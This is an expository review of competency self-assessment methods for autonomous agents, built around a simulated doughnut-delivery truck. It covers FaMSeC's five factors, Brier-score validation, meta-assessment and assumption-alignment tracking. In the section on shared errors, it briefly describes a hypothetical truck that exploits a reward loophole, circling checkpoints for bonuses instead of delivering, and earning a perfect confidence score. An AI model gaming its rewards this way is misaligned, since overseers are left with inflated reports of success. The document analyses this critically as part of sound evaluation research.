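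The experiments also provide values for $q$, the chance that things go well even though something is wrong. When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6% of the time, so the product came reasonably close to the true chance of safety. The truck's 0.58 would rise only to 0.63 with the car's value of $q$, or 0.60 with the underwater vehicle's. However, a delivery truck with a slightly wrong map may reach its destination far more often than a vehicle with a stuck fin, and then the product would be much too low.

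Logistic regression may be the most practical of these methods for FaMSeC. It learns from past cases how much weight to give each input, so the scores wouldn't need a common scale, and the weights could allow for some of the overlap between factors. It would need a large set of deliveries with all five scores and the actual results. No such set exists, because three of the scores have no complete method. Logistic regression also adds its inputs, so high scores could offset a very low one, as they do in an average.

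### Putting the scores into words

Few supervisors would know what to make of an expected outcome of 0.52. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, translated the score into five phrases for people who were guiding a simulated robot through a grid of obstacles and craters. They also gave each phrase an explanation:

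| Score | Phrase | What the robot expects |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.75 | Very bad | To fall far short of the user's expectations |
| −0.75 to −0.25 | Bad | To fall short of them |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | Fair | An equal chance of exceeding them or falling short |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Good | To exceed them |
| 0.75 to 1 | Very good | To exceed them greatly |

The phrase appeared above the map in a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Participants read an overview of the phrases and took a short quiz before they started.

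Some of the explanations don't match the score. One of the earlier example deliveries succeeds 90% of the time but scores −0.14. It would get the phrase "fair", and the dispatcher would read the false explanation that success and failure are equally likely. A truck that always arrives after nine steps would get "very good", although it exceeds the standard by only one step's penalty.

The formula Conlon and colleagues print for this study also lacks a logarithm and counts shortfalls as negative numbers. Taken literally, it can't give a score below zero, so no robot could report "bad" confidence. A task with equal average gains and losses would score 0.46, which counts as "good". These phrases make sense only with the standard formula for expected outcome, which gives such a task a 0.

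The choice of summary rule matters just as much when the scores are put into words. For the same truck on the same delivery, the average of 0.52 would be reported as "good" and the worst-case score of −1 as "very bad". Solver quality needs its own phrases, such as "as good as the reference planner", because subtracting 1 and using the same table would rate a solver that exactly matched an optimal reference as only "fair".

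Israelsen and Ahmed describe an earlier study in which 255 people decided whether to dispatch a simulated delivery truck. Some participants saw a score for either expected outcome or solver quality, and others saw both. Each score appeared as a point on a graded scale like those in questionnaires. Participants who saw both scores had to combine them themselves, which is manageable with two scores but would be harder with five.

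A single phrase can also lead to the wrong decision even when it is accurate. With the unfinished policy, the truck would correctly report "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal, and a dispatcher who saw only that would probably cancel the delivery. If the report added "because the planner has not finished", the dispatcher could give it more time and ask again.

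## Do the scores match what the agent can actually do?

A truck can report "very good confidence" and still fail on most of its deliveries. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish an agent's perceived competence, which its scores express, from its actual competence, which only its results can show. They compare the gap to the Dunning–Kruger effect, a bias that leads people with little skill at a task to overestimate their performance. Someone therefore has to check the scores against the agent's results.

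Such a check measures how accurately the truck predicts its own success, however well or badly it drives. A truck that forecasts failure and always fails has assessed itself accurately, even though it performs badly. If a truck forecasts even odds but delivers nine times out of ten, its forecasts are too low, and it will spend too many days in the depot despite performing well.

### Scoring a forecast

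A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and results:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(f_n - o_n)^2$$

Here $f_n$ is the forecast probability of success for delivery $n$, and $o_n$ is 1 if the delivery succeeded and 0 if it failed. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. If a truck always forecasts 0.9 and half its deliveries succeed, its score is $0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.41$.

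| Forecast | Deliveries that succeed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | None | 0.0025 |

The truck that never delivers anything gets the best score in the table. If the true chance of success is $p$, a forecast of $f$ has an expected score of

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the penalty for a wrong forecast. The second comes from the randomness of the task, and no forecast can remove it. For the overconfident truck in the first row, the terms are 0.16 and 0.25. The expected score is lowest when $f = p$, so a forecast above or below $p$ raises it. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

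Israelsen and colleagues say that a truck that is persistently over- or underconfident about evading the gang will have a higher (worse) Brier score than a well-calibrated truck, whose forecasts match how often it succeeds. This holds if both trucks face the same odds. If the odds differ, the miscalibrated truck can score better. For example, a truck that forecasts 0.7 and succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.13, while a perfectly calibrated truck on a route with a 50% chance of success scores 0.25.

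Calibration alone also isn't enough for a dispatcher. Suppose half of all routes have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. A truck that always forecasts 0.5 is calibrated on average, but its forecasts don't help the dispatcher choose which routes to cancel. A truck that forecasts 0.9 on the easy routes and 0.1 on the hard ones is also calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.09 instead of 0.25 (lower is better).

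### Why the outcome score isn't a forecast

The Brier score needs probabilities, and the main version of the expected-outcome score, $I_O$, isn't one. It compares the average excess over the minimum acceptable result with the average shortfall. An engineer could rescale it from the range −1 to +1 to the range 0 to 1, but the Brier score would then punish agents whose models are exactly right. Three of the earlier example tasks show this:

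| True chance of success | $I_O$ | $I_O$ rescaled | Expected Brier score, rescaled $I_O$ | Expected Brier score, true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The version that counts only successes and failures doesn't have this problem, because when $k = 1$, rescaling its score normally recovers the probability of success.

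Israelsen and colleagues cite three papers as showing how to use Brier scores to check outcome scores built on partial-moment ratios. In two of them, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed instead scored the forecast probability that the task would succeed, without converting it to a ratio. The third is Conlon and colleagues' 2022 paper on a simulated aircraft, and its abstract doesn't mention Brier scores.

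The 2025 extension of that work by Conlon and colleagues doesn't include a Brier score either. They simulated 25 one-minute flights in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 meters per second, then scored the results with generalized outcome assessment. In calm air, the aircraft almost always visited three of its six targets, and it reported very good confidence in visiting at least three. In wind, it visited 2.5 on average, and its confidence in visiting at least three fell to about even. The scores moved in the right direction, but the scores and the results came from the same 50 flights, so this didn't test prediction.

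If an outcome score includes margins, any check of it must include them too. Engineers could compare the average excess and shortfall that the truck predicted with the averages from its real deliveries. They could also test the whole forecast distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible minimum. Israelsen and colleagues list the choice of other scoring rules among the open problems.

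### Tests on learned models

The best numerical evidence comes from the two papers on neural-network models of the world. In 2022, Acharya and colleagues trained a network on recordings of random actions, then had it forecast what would happen when a planner pursued a goal. This is a fairly demanding test, because purposeful behavior can lead to situations that random actions seldom reach. The two tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and pushing a ball to a target with a jointed arm. For each task, they compared 1,000 forecasts with the simulated outcomes.

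The researchers' network scored 0.145 on the pole task and 0.088 on the arm task. A second network, which assumed bell-shaped errors and had no memory of earlier steps, scored 0.218 and 0.199. A third made a single prediction with no uncertainty, so its forecasts were always 0 or 1. Its Brier score was therefore the share of forecasts that were wrong, which was 31% on the pole task and 16% on the arm task. When the researchers added random noise to the pole task, the third network was wrong 49% of the time, while the researchers' network scored 0.175. A plot of forecast probabilities against actual success rates on the arm task also showed that the researchers' network was the best calibrated of the three, though not perfectly.

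In a 2023 follow-up, Acharya and colleagues used 250 scenarios per task and tested each model with ample and with limited training data. The agent succeeded if it got the ball, or a simulated drone, to a target in time.

| Task and training data | 2023 method | 2022 method | Bell-curve network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, ample | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Arm, a tenth as much | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
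| Drone, ample | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, limited | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The new method scored best in every comparison, but the size of the scores also matters. An agent that always forecast 0.5 would score 0.25 without any model, and every score for the two older methods is worse than that. The worst, 0.782, is what an agent would get if it were always certain and wrong 78% of the time. The new method's 0.245 for the drone with limited data is barely better than 0.25. On the arm task, the new method scored slightly better with less data, but with 250 scenarios a difference that small could easily be chance.

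The 2022 method scored 0.088 on the arm task in its own paper, but 0.391 or worse a year later. The two versions of the task differed. For example, the earlier one required the ball to end up moving slowly, and the later one had a time limit. The worse result suggests that good calibration on one version of a task may not carry over to another. An engineer who changes the truck's deadline should probably check its forecasts again.

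Neither paper gives the overall success rate for its tasks, so the good scores are harder to judge. The best score in the 2022 paper is 0.060, for an arm with variations in strength that the model had no information about. If 94% of those attempts had ended the same way, an agent could have scored 0.056 by forecasting that rate every time. Comparisons between the models are still informative because all of them were tested on the same tasks.

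In both papers, all the "actual" results came from the simulators that had produced the training data. The tests therefore show how well a network can learn a simulator, not how well the simulator matches the world. Acharya and colleagues named a test on a real drone as a longer-term goal.

### The plot of 341 road networks

The main evidence for the delivery truck is a scatter plot in an appendix to the 2025 article. Each dot is one of 341 random road networks, placed by its expected-outcome and solver-quality scores. The dot's color shows whether a single delivery on that network succeeded, meaning its total reward was at least zero. The truck received +2000 for arriving and −200 per step, so it had to arrive uncaught within ten steps to succeed.

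Successes are denser where both scores are high. A few also appear where both are low, which Israelsen and colleagues describe as lucky. They made the plot only after settling the formulas, so they couldn't have adjusted the formulas to improve the plot. They take the pattern as a sign that the scores convey what they should.

The paper doesn't report any statistic for how well the scores match actual success, such as a correlation, a Brier score or the success rate in each part of the plot. One result per network is enough to calculate success rates if engineers group the networks by outcome score. With ten groups of about 34, each rate would have a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. It would also be useful to know whether solver quality helps predict success among networks with similar outcome scores, because otherwise the solver-quality score adds nothing to the forecast.

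A larger problem is that Israelsen and colleagues drew each result from the same simulated distribution of rewards that the outcome score summarizes. Some association between score and result is therefore practically guaranteed unless the formula is badly wrong.

The draws may not have been individual deliveries. The article reports total rewards of 793.35 for one lucky result and −705.87 for one unlucky result, but under the stated rewards, every undiscounted total is a multiple of 200. Both figures would make sense if the developers had drawn them from a smooth curve fitted to the simulated totals. The plot is therefore a reasonable check that the formulas work as intended, but weak evidence that a truck's confidence matches its performance on the road.

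### What a full validation would cover

A US defense research agency, DARPA (2019), launched a program called Competency-Aware Machine Learning to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance. In the agency's description of the program, DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning*, the aims include keeping track of the conditions under which a system learned its abilities and the situations in which its strategies apply. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the program asked its research teams for measures of four things:

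| Criterion | Question | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment include everything that affects competence? | It includes traffic and the gang's speed, but leaves out fog |
| Correctness | Is the effect of each influence right? | It predicts that fog costs one step, when it costs four |
| Fidelity | Are the predicted levels of competence accurate? | It forecasts 0.9 and succeeds half the time |
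| Reliability | Does the agent keep performing at the level it stated? | It succeeds 90% of the time in June and 60% in December |

Coverage and correctness here concern the causes of good and bad performance, whereas the two parts of command interpretation with the same names concern the user's wishes.

The program applied these criteria to agents that did not use the reports to improve their own performance. Otherwise, a truck could correctly forecast failure on its planned route, switch routes because its confidence was low, and then succeed, which would make the forecast look wrong.

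Brier scores measure fidelity. They help test reliability only if someone keeps calculating them as conditions change, and they don't identify which influence an agent has missed or misjudged. An engineer could look for missed influences by changing one condition at a time, such as fog, and checking whether the truck's forecasts change with its results.

### Whether the reports help people

The developers have also tested whether the reports improve people's decisions. In the dispatching study that Israelsen and Ahmed describe, each of the 255 paid online participants made 40 decisions, and a control group saw no self-confidence scores. Successful deliveries raised a participant's pay, captures lowered it a lot, and cancellations lowered it a little. The reports had a strong positive effect on participants' total scores, a weaker one on how much they said they trusted the truck, and almost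 none on how long they took to decide. According to the 2025 article, the group with both reports did significantly better than the others. A later study also compared real reports with randomly generated ones, which helps rule out that any report would have improved decisions. Israelsen and colleagues describe its findings as similar.

These results show that people can use the scores when they are informative, but not that the scores would be informative outside the simulation, because the developers assumed that the truck's model was perfect and that the truck had understood the command. If the model were wrong, people who acted on the scores could make worse decisions. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign that participants' expectations matched the truck's real abilities on a difficult task. That is possible, but an average can't establish it. Better evidence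 would be that trust rose for tasks the truck could do and fell for those it couldn't.

### Errors shared by the agent and its scores

The central objection to FaMSeC is that the agent computes most of its scores from its own model, so the scores inherit the model's errors. Suppose the simulated gang crosses one intersection per step and catches the truck on 10% of runs, while the real gang crosses two and catches it on half of them. The truck forecasts a 0.9 probability of escaping. This forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.09 when engineers check it against more runs of the truck's own simulation, but a much worse 0.41 when they check it against real deliveries. Underestimating the gang's speed both gets the truck caught and makes it overconfident. Israelsen and colleagues compare this problem to the psychologist David Dunning's argument that people need competence to recognize that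 they lack it.

They reply that the outside standard and the scores for earlier steps are safeguards. For example, if the sensors show the gang crossing two intersections in one step, the model validity score should fall, and the dispatcher should then stop trusting the forecast of 0.9.

Israelsen and colleagues concede that this protection is limited. Earlier scores can expose an error only if the agent can compute them and the error lowers them. Before the first delivery on a network, the truck has no observations that could lower model validity. Solver quality can't reveal this error either, because the candidate and trusted solvers both plan against the same slow gang in the model and can match perfectly even if the real gang is faster.

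A standard can even share the agent's flaws. Israelsen and colleagues warn that an agent might exploit loopholes in its rewards if the standard also consists only of rewards. Suppose the designers add +500 for each checkpoint the truck passes, to encourage progress, but forget to limit it to the first visit. The bonus outweighs the 200-point penalty for each step, so a truck that avoids the gang and circles two neighboring checkpoints until the simulation ends collects a large total without delivering anything. If the standard is a total of at least zero, the truck's expected-outcome score is a perfect 1. A standard based on the number of doughnuts delivered would expose the problem.

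Israelsen and colleagues conclude that accurate self-assessment also requires objective measures of how well an agent's forecasts and decisions turn out. They also say that any statistical method of this kind has blind spots, and that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. This seems right, and it means that the most important evidence the framework lacks is real results.

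Engineers could find large errors quickly. If a truck forecasts a 0.9 chance of success and the forecast is right, only about one in 600 sets of ten deliveries would have five or fewer successes. If the truck forecasts 0.9 but its true chance is 0.8, engineers need more data, about 85 deliveries for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard significance test.

The deliveries must also include some with low forecasts. If the dispatcher cancels every run with a forecast below 0.7, no one will learn whether the low forecasts were right, and a truck that greatly underestimates its chances will go undetected. One remedy would be to send the truck, with an empty cargo box, on a random share of the runs it predicts will fail.

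### Predicting whether a self-assessment is right

Once engineers have real results, they can train a second model to predict when the first assessment will be wrong. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) calls this a second-level assessment. The first-level assessment estimates the probability of success using assumption-alignment tracking, which monitors the robot's design assumptions. The robot predicts success if the estimate is above 0.5 and failure otherwise. The second-level model estimates the probability that this prediction is correct.

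It uses four pieces of information:

- how far the current situation is from the most similar ones in the first model's training data
- how probable the first model considers its own prediction
- how much of the predicted total cost, such as time, the robot has already used up
- how much of the task it has completed

A prediction should be more reliable when the situation is familiar, when the first model is more confident, and when less of the task remains. The second-level model uses a separate set of cases with known results to learn how much each of these conditions matters.

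Cao and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach its charger in time and on a real arm that arranged nine blocks on a table. They disrupted the simulated robot with noisy or distorted camera images, faulty steering and changes of speed, and the arm with camera failures. They measured discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten bands.

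| Model | Charger: discrimination | Charger: calibration error | Blocks: discrimination | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First-level, extra training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second-level | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Simpler methods can achieve a similarly large drop in calibration error. Standard recalibration learns, for instance, that forecasts of 0.9 come true only 70% of the time, and changes them to 0.7. On the charger task, two such methods cut the error to 0.7% and 1.3%. They hardly changed discrimination, because they keep the forecasts in the same order. If the truck gives the same forecast for an easy route and a hard one, the two forecasts will still be equal after recalibration.

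The gains in discrimination are harder to interpret, because the first-level figures measure how well a model separates successes from failures, while the second-level figures measure how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. A rise from 0.774 to 0.948 therefore doesn't mean that the robot became that much better at predicting success. Cao and colleagues leave the best way to combine the two levels to future work. One simple way is to use the second-level probability to correct the first-level prediction. If the truck predicts success and the second model gives that prediction a 30% chance of being correct, the truck's chance of success is 30%.

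This approach partly answers the objection about shared errors, because the second model learns from what happened rather than from the robot's simulations. If the truck's forecasts are always overconfident near the bridge, the second model could learn to discount them there. But it can only learn from mistakes like those in its training data. If the gang changes its tactics and the software's measurements don't change, both the forecasts and the second model will be wrong.

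It is also less suited to a dispatcher's decision than the results suggest. Before the truck leaves, elapsed time and task progress are both zero, so two of the four inputs are the same for every delivery. On the charger task, models with only two inputs had a discrimination between 0.675 and 0.881, depending on which two. FaMSeC could supply other inputs available before departure, such as solver quality and the number of intersections. Engineers would still need a record of real deliveries, including failures, to train the second model.

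## Is the division into five complete, or arbitrary?

Israelsen and colleagues call their list of five factors "not necessarily exhaustive" and accept that other people could reasonably add to it. Some factors are unnecessary in simple cases. If an MDP describes a task perfectly and its rewards match the user's wishes exactly, command interpretation and model validity have nothing to measure. An agent that can compute the optimal policy doesn't need a solver-quality score. Two factors can also merge. For example, a truck might set out without knowing how often its turns succeed and estimate the rate as it drives. Improving the model is then part of planning, so a bad estimate counts against both model validity and solver quality.

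These concessions leave open whether the five factors are a good set. A good set should be complete, so that every cause of failure lowers at least one score. It should avoid redundancy, so that each factor gives a supervisor information the other four don't. A low score should also indicate one cause, so that someone knows what to repair.

### Failures that start outside the planner

Suppose fog covers the town, the roadside sensors miss the gang about half the time, and the truck drives onto a bridge where the gang is waiting. The truck had interpreted its orders correctly, and its policy was the best one for a truck that always has the gang's location. The forecast looked good because the simulation always gave the truck that location.

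Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that FaMSeC takes perception for granted. They call this a first step and note that it fits the common practice of designing sensing, reasoning and action as separate modules. They hope a later framework will cover all three together.

Some perception failures could already count as model errors. The truck's MDP assumes that the gang's position is always visible, and fog breaks that assumption. A partially observable MDP also gives the probability of each sensor reading for each true position. If it puts the chance of a missed sighting at 5% when the real figure is 50%, the model is wrong in the same way as one with the wrong speed for the gang. Israelsen and colleagues say that the current factors would not account for limits in perception even for an agent with a partially observable MDP. That seems slightly too pessimistic. A simulation that generates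 sensor readings as well as moves would include any noise the model describes, so poor but accurately modeled sensors would lower the expected-outcome score.

Detecting a wrong sensor model is harder because the software has only the sensors' reports. If the sensors miss the gang for a few steps, it seems to vanish and reappear three intersections away. The surprise index would fall, but an engineer might conclude that the gang had become faster. If a sensor always places the gang one street north of its true position, the error is even harder to notice because the reported moves look normal. Model validity could stay high until the gang catches the truck from what appears to be a street away.

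Hardware can fail too. Israelsen and colleagues mention several things that designers may have assumed about it, such as that the truck fits on every road, can get over potholes and has a processor that keeps working in hot weather. When one of these fails, an existing score might fall, but something could easily hide the problem:

| Fault | Score that could fall | What could hide the fault |
|---|---|---|
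| A hot processor completes 200 searches per move instead of 1,000 | Solver quality | Engineers computed the score on a cool processor |
| Worn steering often misses turns | Model validity | The log contains too few turns |
| Faulty software turns right when the policy says left | Model validity | The log stores the command sent to the wheels, not the policy's choice |
| The cargo door opens and the doughnuts fall out | Command interpretation, for poor coverage | The model has no state for the cargo, and nobody can yet measure coverage |

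Other agents cause a different difficulty because they can adapt. The truck's model treats the gang as part of the environment, with fixed odds for each move, but those odds can change if the gang studies the truck. If the truck takes the market road every night, the gang may learn to wait there, and the model will still fit the logs from before the gang changed its behavior well.

The framework doesn't cover teams of agents, though Israelsen and colleagues say some of its concepts may transfer. Suppose the bakery sends out two trucks, each with a 90% chance of success on its own. If both plan to unload at the same time in a bay that holds one truck, at least one will be late. Each truck's model could include the other truck, but no score describes their joint plan.

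Changes during a task don't require a sixth factor, because software can recompute the existing scores as real observations replace simulated ones. Conlon and colleagues point out that a supervisor who adjusts a robot's autonomy needs to know how the robot's competency may change during the mission. Their event-triggered method uses the surprise index, so it would not trigger a reassessment if a dispatcher phoned to change the destination, because that changes the task, not the model's accuracy.

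A badly chosen standard can cause failure, but none of the five scores covers it. For example, the unstated ten-step deadline could lead a dispatcher to hold back a truck that would have arrived in time for the shop. Command interpretation compares the agent's rewards with the user's wishes, but no factor compares the standard with those wishes.

Apart from bad standards and joint plans, nearly every failure fits under some factor, mainly because model validity is so broad. Anything the model didn't allow for counts as a model error, whether it comes from fog, steering or the gang. This makes the list complete almost by definition, but that means little unless someone can compute a score that falls when the fault occurs. DARPA's coverage criterion requires such a score.

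### Overlap between factors and the causes of a low score

None of the five definitions is redundant. For each factor, there is a truck failure that lowers its score while the other four can stay high. The scores that engineers can compute overlap more. For example, solver quality tends to be low on hard road networks because its surrogate model is crude, and expected outcome is already lower on those networks.

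Whether a factor is redundant also depends on how the report will be used. A dispatcher who must send or cancel the truck immediately learns little from solver quality beyond what expected outcome already reflects, but one who can wait an hour learns from it that more computing time might help.

Engineers could test whether any of the five scores is redundant, but the data they would need do not exist yet. They would collect all five scores for several hundred deliveries, fit a model that predicts success from them, and check how much worse its predictions get when each score is left out in turn.

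Tracing a low score to one cause is the hardest requirement to meet. Because of the one-way dependence among the scores, a low expected outcome can come from the roads, the solver or the model. Model validity is even less specific, since fog, worn steering and a faster gang can all lower it. Naming the variable behind the score would be an easy improvement, because Conlon and colleagues' software already calculates a surprise index for each variable and keeps the lowest. A report of "low model validity because of the gang's position" wouldn't distinguish fog from faster motorcycles, but an engineer who read it wouldn't need to inspect the steering.

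### Why there are five

The best defense of the division is that it follows the steps of a model-based planner. Each step produces something an engineer can inspect, and each factor is a score for one of these products. Two engineers working from the same software diagram would probably list similar factors. The diagram also shows where a new factor belongs. If the truck has a perception module, for example, that module needs its own score, which affects the scores that rely on the module's output.

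The choice of five factors is less justified. Correctness and coverage can fail separately, so command interpretation could count as two factors. Model validity could be split into three, one each for the roads, the gang and the sensors. The number depends on how detailed the diagram is. A dispatcher may struggle with five scores, though an engineer who has to repair the truck may want a dozen.

The defense is also limited to agents that plan in these steps, though they don't have to use an MDP. Israelsen and colleagues report that researchers have applied versions of the expected-outcome and model-validity scores to a motion planner that builds paths by random sampling. But model-free reinforcement learning agents learn directly which action to take, without planning in these steps. A truck of this kind has no transition probabilities to compare with its logs, and no solver runs before a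 delivery.

How many factors apply depends on where the truck practiced. If it practiced in a simulator, engineers can treat the simulator as its model and the training as its solver, and can judge both. If it practiced only on real roads, it has no way to simulate a delivery on a new network, and the five factors would reduce to about two. Command interpretation would still apply, because the designers chose the rewards. Past performance would apply too, but any forecast would have to come from the same record, so the expected-outcome score would largely repeat the past-performance score.

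### Checking assumptions one by one

Assumption-alignment tracking divides competence by design assumption instead of by planning step. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) generalized it and tested it on more tasks.

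The designer lists the assumptions behind each of the robot's algorithms. These can be about inputs, such as a camera picture with little noise, or outputs, such as a map that stays consistent over time. For each assumption, the designer writes a small program, called an alignment checker, that measures how well the assumption holds. A few progress checkers measure overall progress on the task, for example by the robot's average speed or the share of the distance covered.

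The robot's planner estimates how much longer the task would take if every assumption held. The software then searches records of past runs for moments when the checkers gave similar readings, and looks up how long the rest of each run took compared with the plan. If that ratio is $\eta_n$ for past moment $n$, the estimated total time is

$$\hat{T}_n = t + C_t\,\eta_n$$

where $t$ is the time already spent and $C_t$ is the planner's estimate of the time left. Suppose the truck has driven for two steps and its planner expects four more. The software finds three similar moments with ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 because some are more similar than others. The estimated totals are 6, 8 and 12 steps. If the deadline is ten steps, the estimated chance of success is 0.8.

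This method could do better than FaMSeC in the fog. If the designer had listed "the sensors report every passing motorcycle", a checker could compare neighboring sensors. When the gang triggered the second sensor on a road but not the first, the checker would report a sensor fault, perhaps before the truck reached the bridge. That report would be more useful to an engineer than a general drop in model validity. But the software could estimate how much the fault matters only if its records included earlier runs with faulty sensors.

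Cao and colleagues tested the method on the charger and block tasks, which they later used for the second-level model, and on a simulated robot in a grid maze. In the charger task, they trained the software on two mazes and tested it on two others. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time (correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes). The researchers caused the violations with a few known kinds of disturbance, so this mainly shows that the checkers respond to faults their designers anticipated.

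In all three tasks, the full method distinguished future successes from future failures well by halfway through the allotted time. In the charger and block tasks, the alignment checkers made this possible much earlier than the progress checkers did. Telling them apart took longer in the grid maze, where the robot could sense only its immediate surroundings and had to move before it could discover that an assumption was false.

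Tests with sudden changes show how the two kinds of checker fail. When the charger robot's camera became noisy after 60 seconds, the prediction from alignment checkers alone dropped at once. The prediction from progress checkers alone took a long time to fall because the robot had started well. In another run, the researchers damaged a wheel more severely than in any training run. The alignment checkers detected the problem, but the software kept predicting success for a long time because it had no comparable run to learn from.

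In a test with the real arm, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it. The checker meant to detect moving objects didn't work properly, so with the alignment checkers alone, the software confidently predicted success. With the progress checkers, it predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds. Progress checkers serve much the same purpose as past performance does in FaMSeC, since both use actual results to reveal causes that nobody listed.

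### The dispute over listing assumptions

Cao and colleagues criticize FaMSeC because there is not yet a systematic method for identifying all the factors, assessing them accurately and combining them into an overall confidence. The criticisms about assessing and combining factors still hold. The criticism about identifying them is only partly fair, because the steps of a planner provide a method for finding factors, though the result depends on how someone diagrams those steps. Assumption-alignment tracking has a similar weakness, because its list of assumptions depends on what the designer thinks of. In the charger task, for example, the researchers had no checker for whether the camera was in its expected position.

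Assumption-alignment tracking has an advantage in integration because it learns from past runs how much each pattern of violations matters, so nobody has to decide whether a bad camera reading should outweigh a good speed reading. But FaMSeC lets an agent compute its expected-outcome score for a new task without records of similar runs, provided it has a model.

Cao and colleagues also say that FaMSeC uses only progress checkers. This seems to conflict with their comparison of FaMSeC's elements to the whole process of identifying assumptions and designing both kinds of checker. Solver quality doesn't measure progress through a task, and model validity, at least by definition, tests an assumption directly.

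Israelsen and colleagues reply that there are too many assumptions to list and check, and that designers cannot know in advance which ones will matter. An agent can also go wrong without breaking any of them, like the truck that circles two checkpoints to collect bonuses. They add that supervisors usually think about how a worker is likely to behave before delegating a task, rather than examining the worker's assumptions.

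The experiments partly support both sides. The checkers and prediction software for the charger robot took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the algorithms that drove it. Cao and colleagues admit that listing every assumption may be impossible, and suggest that designers could save effort by reusing checkers across robots and attaching lists of assumptions to common software libraries.

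But the method can be useful even with an incomplete list. With only some of the checkers, such as those for the sensors, the software could still separate successes from failures well when a tenth of the charger task was done. One reason is that violations tend to occur together. Camera noise, for instance, often made the robot's wheels seem faulty. This overlap makes it harder to trace a problem to its cause, but it also protects against bad checkers. In one run with the real arm, a slight lighting change set off false alarms about brightness and the state of the table. Other checkers confirmed that every block was visible, so the software correctly kept predicting success.

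FaMSeC also relies partly on a list, because someone has to choose which variables the surprise index covers. FaMSeC and assumption-alignment tracking would probably work best together. Alignment checkers could provide the detail that model validity lacks, and the expected-outcome score could serve as one of the progress checkers. Israelsen and colleagues call their strategy complementary to assumption-alignment tracking, and Cao and colleagues recommend studying how to integrate the two.

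### Dividing methods by their evidence

A survey takes a different approach and divides the methods of self-assessment instead of the causes of failure. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, sort them into three classes, which Israelsen and colleagues summarize:

| Class | Source of the assessment | How it might detect the fog problem |
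|---|---|---|
| Test-based | Statistical comparisons, for example between predictions and observations | Sightings of the gang become much rarer than the model predicts |
| Learning-based | A model of competence trained on experience | Earlier trips in fog ended badly |
| Knowledge-based | Facts and rules that experts have written down | A rule says that the sensors need 50 meters of visibility |

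One test-based method, by Alexander Guyer and Thomas Dietterich, gives a calibrated probability that an agent's total reward will fall within a range the user chooses. The competence-aware systems that learn from a supervisor's reactions are learning-based. A knowledge-based system by Esther Aguado and colleagues encodes facts about an underwater vehicle's functions so that the vehicle can diagnose faults and reconfigure itself on long missions.

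Israelsen and colleagues regard FaMSeC as mainly test-based but something of a hybrid. It also learns the surrogate model for solver quality from data and takes its standards from experts. They class assumption-alignment tracking as test-based too, though it arguably spans all three classes, since experts list the assumptions, programs test them, and past runs show how much they matter.

These classes can't replace the five factors, because a test-based method could assess the model, the solver or the forecast. But they show that a factor may need more than one kind of evidence. A test of model validity wouldn't detect the fog until enough sightings had failed to appear. A rule about visibility could warn the dispatcher before the truck left, but only if an expert had thought of fog.

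### Dividing uncertainty in language-model planners

Robots that plan with a language model need a different breakdown, because they may have no explicit model of the world and no separate solver. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) divide a planner's uncertainty into an epistemic part, which is further divided into how clear the instruction is and how familiar the task is, and an intrinsic part, which is the plan's expected success rate. They argue that methods without this division can attribute randomness in the surroundings to the planner, and make the estimate harder to update when the surroundings change. They also cite research showing that people make better decisions when a task is clear and familiar.

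To measure familiarity, they use two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its output on known tasks. The copy tends to be poor on tasks unlike those in training, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar task. A further network, trained on examples, estimates clarity and the success rate. The total uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - \alpha_1(1 - \alpha_2 A_{\text{amb}})\,p + \alpha_3 A_{\text{sim}}$$

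where $A_{\text{amb}}$ is 0 for a clear instruction and 1 for an ambiguous one, $p$ is the expected success rate, $A_{\text{sim}}$ is higher for less familiar tasks, and the $\alpha$ terms are adjustable weights. In kitchen and tabletop experiments, the estimates matched actual results more closely than those of existing methods.

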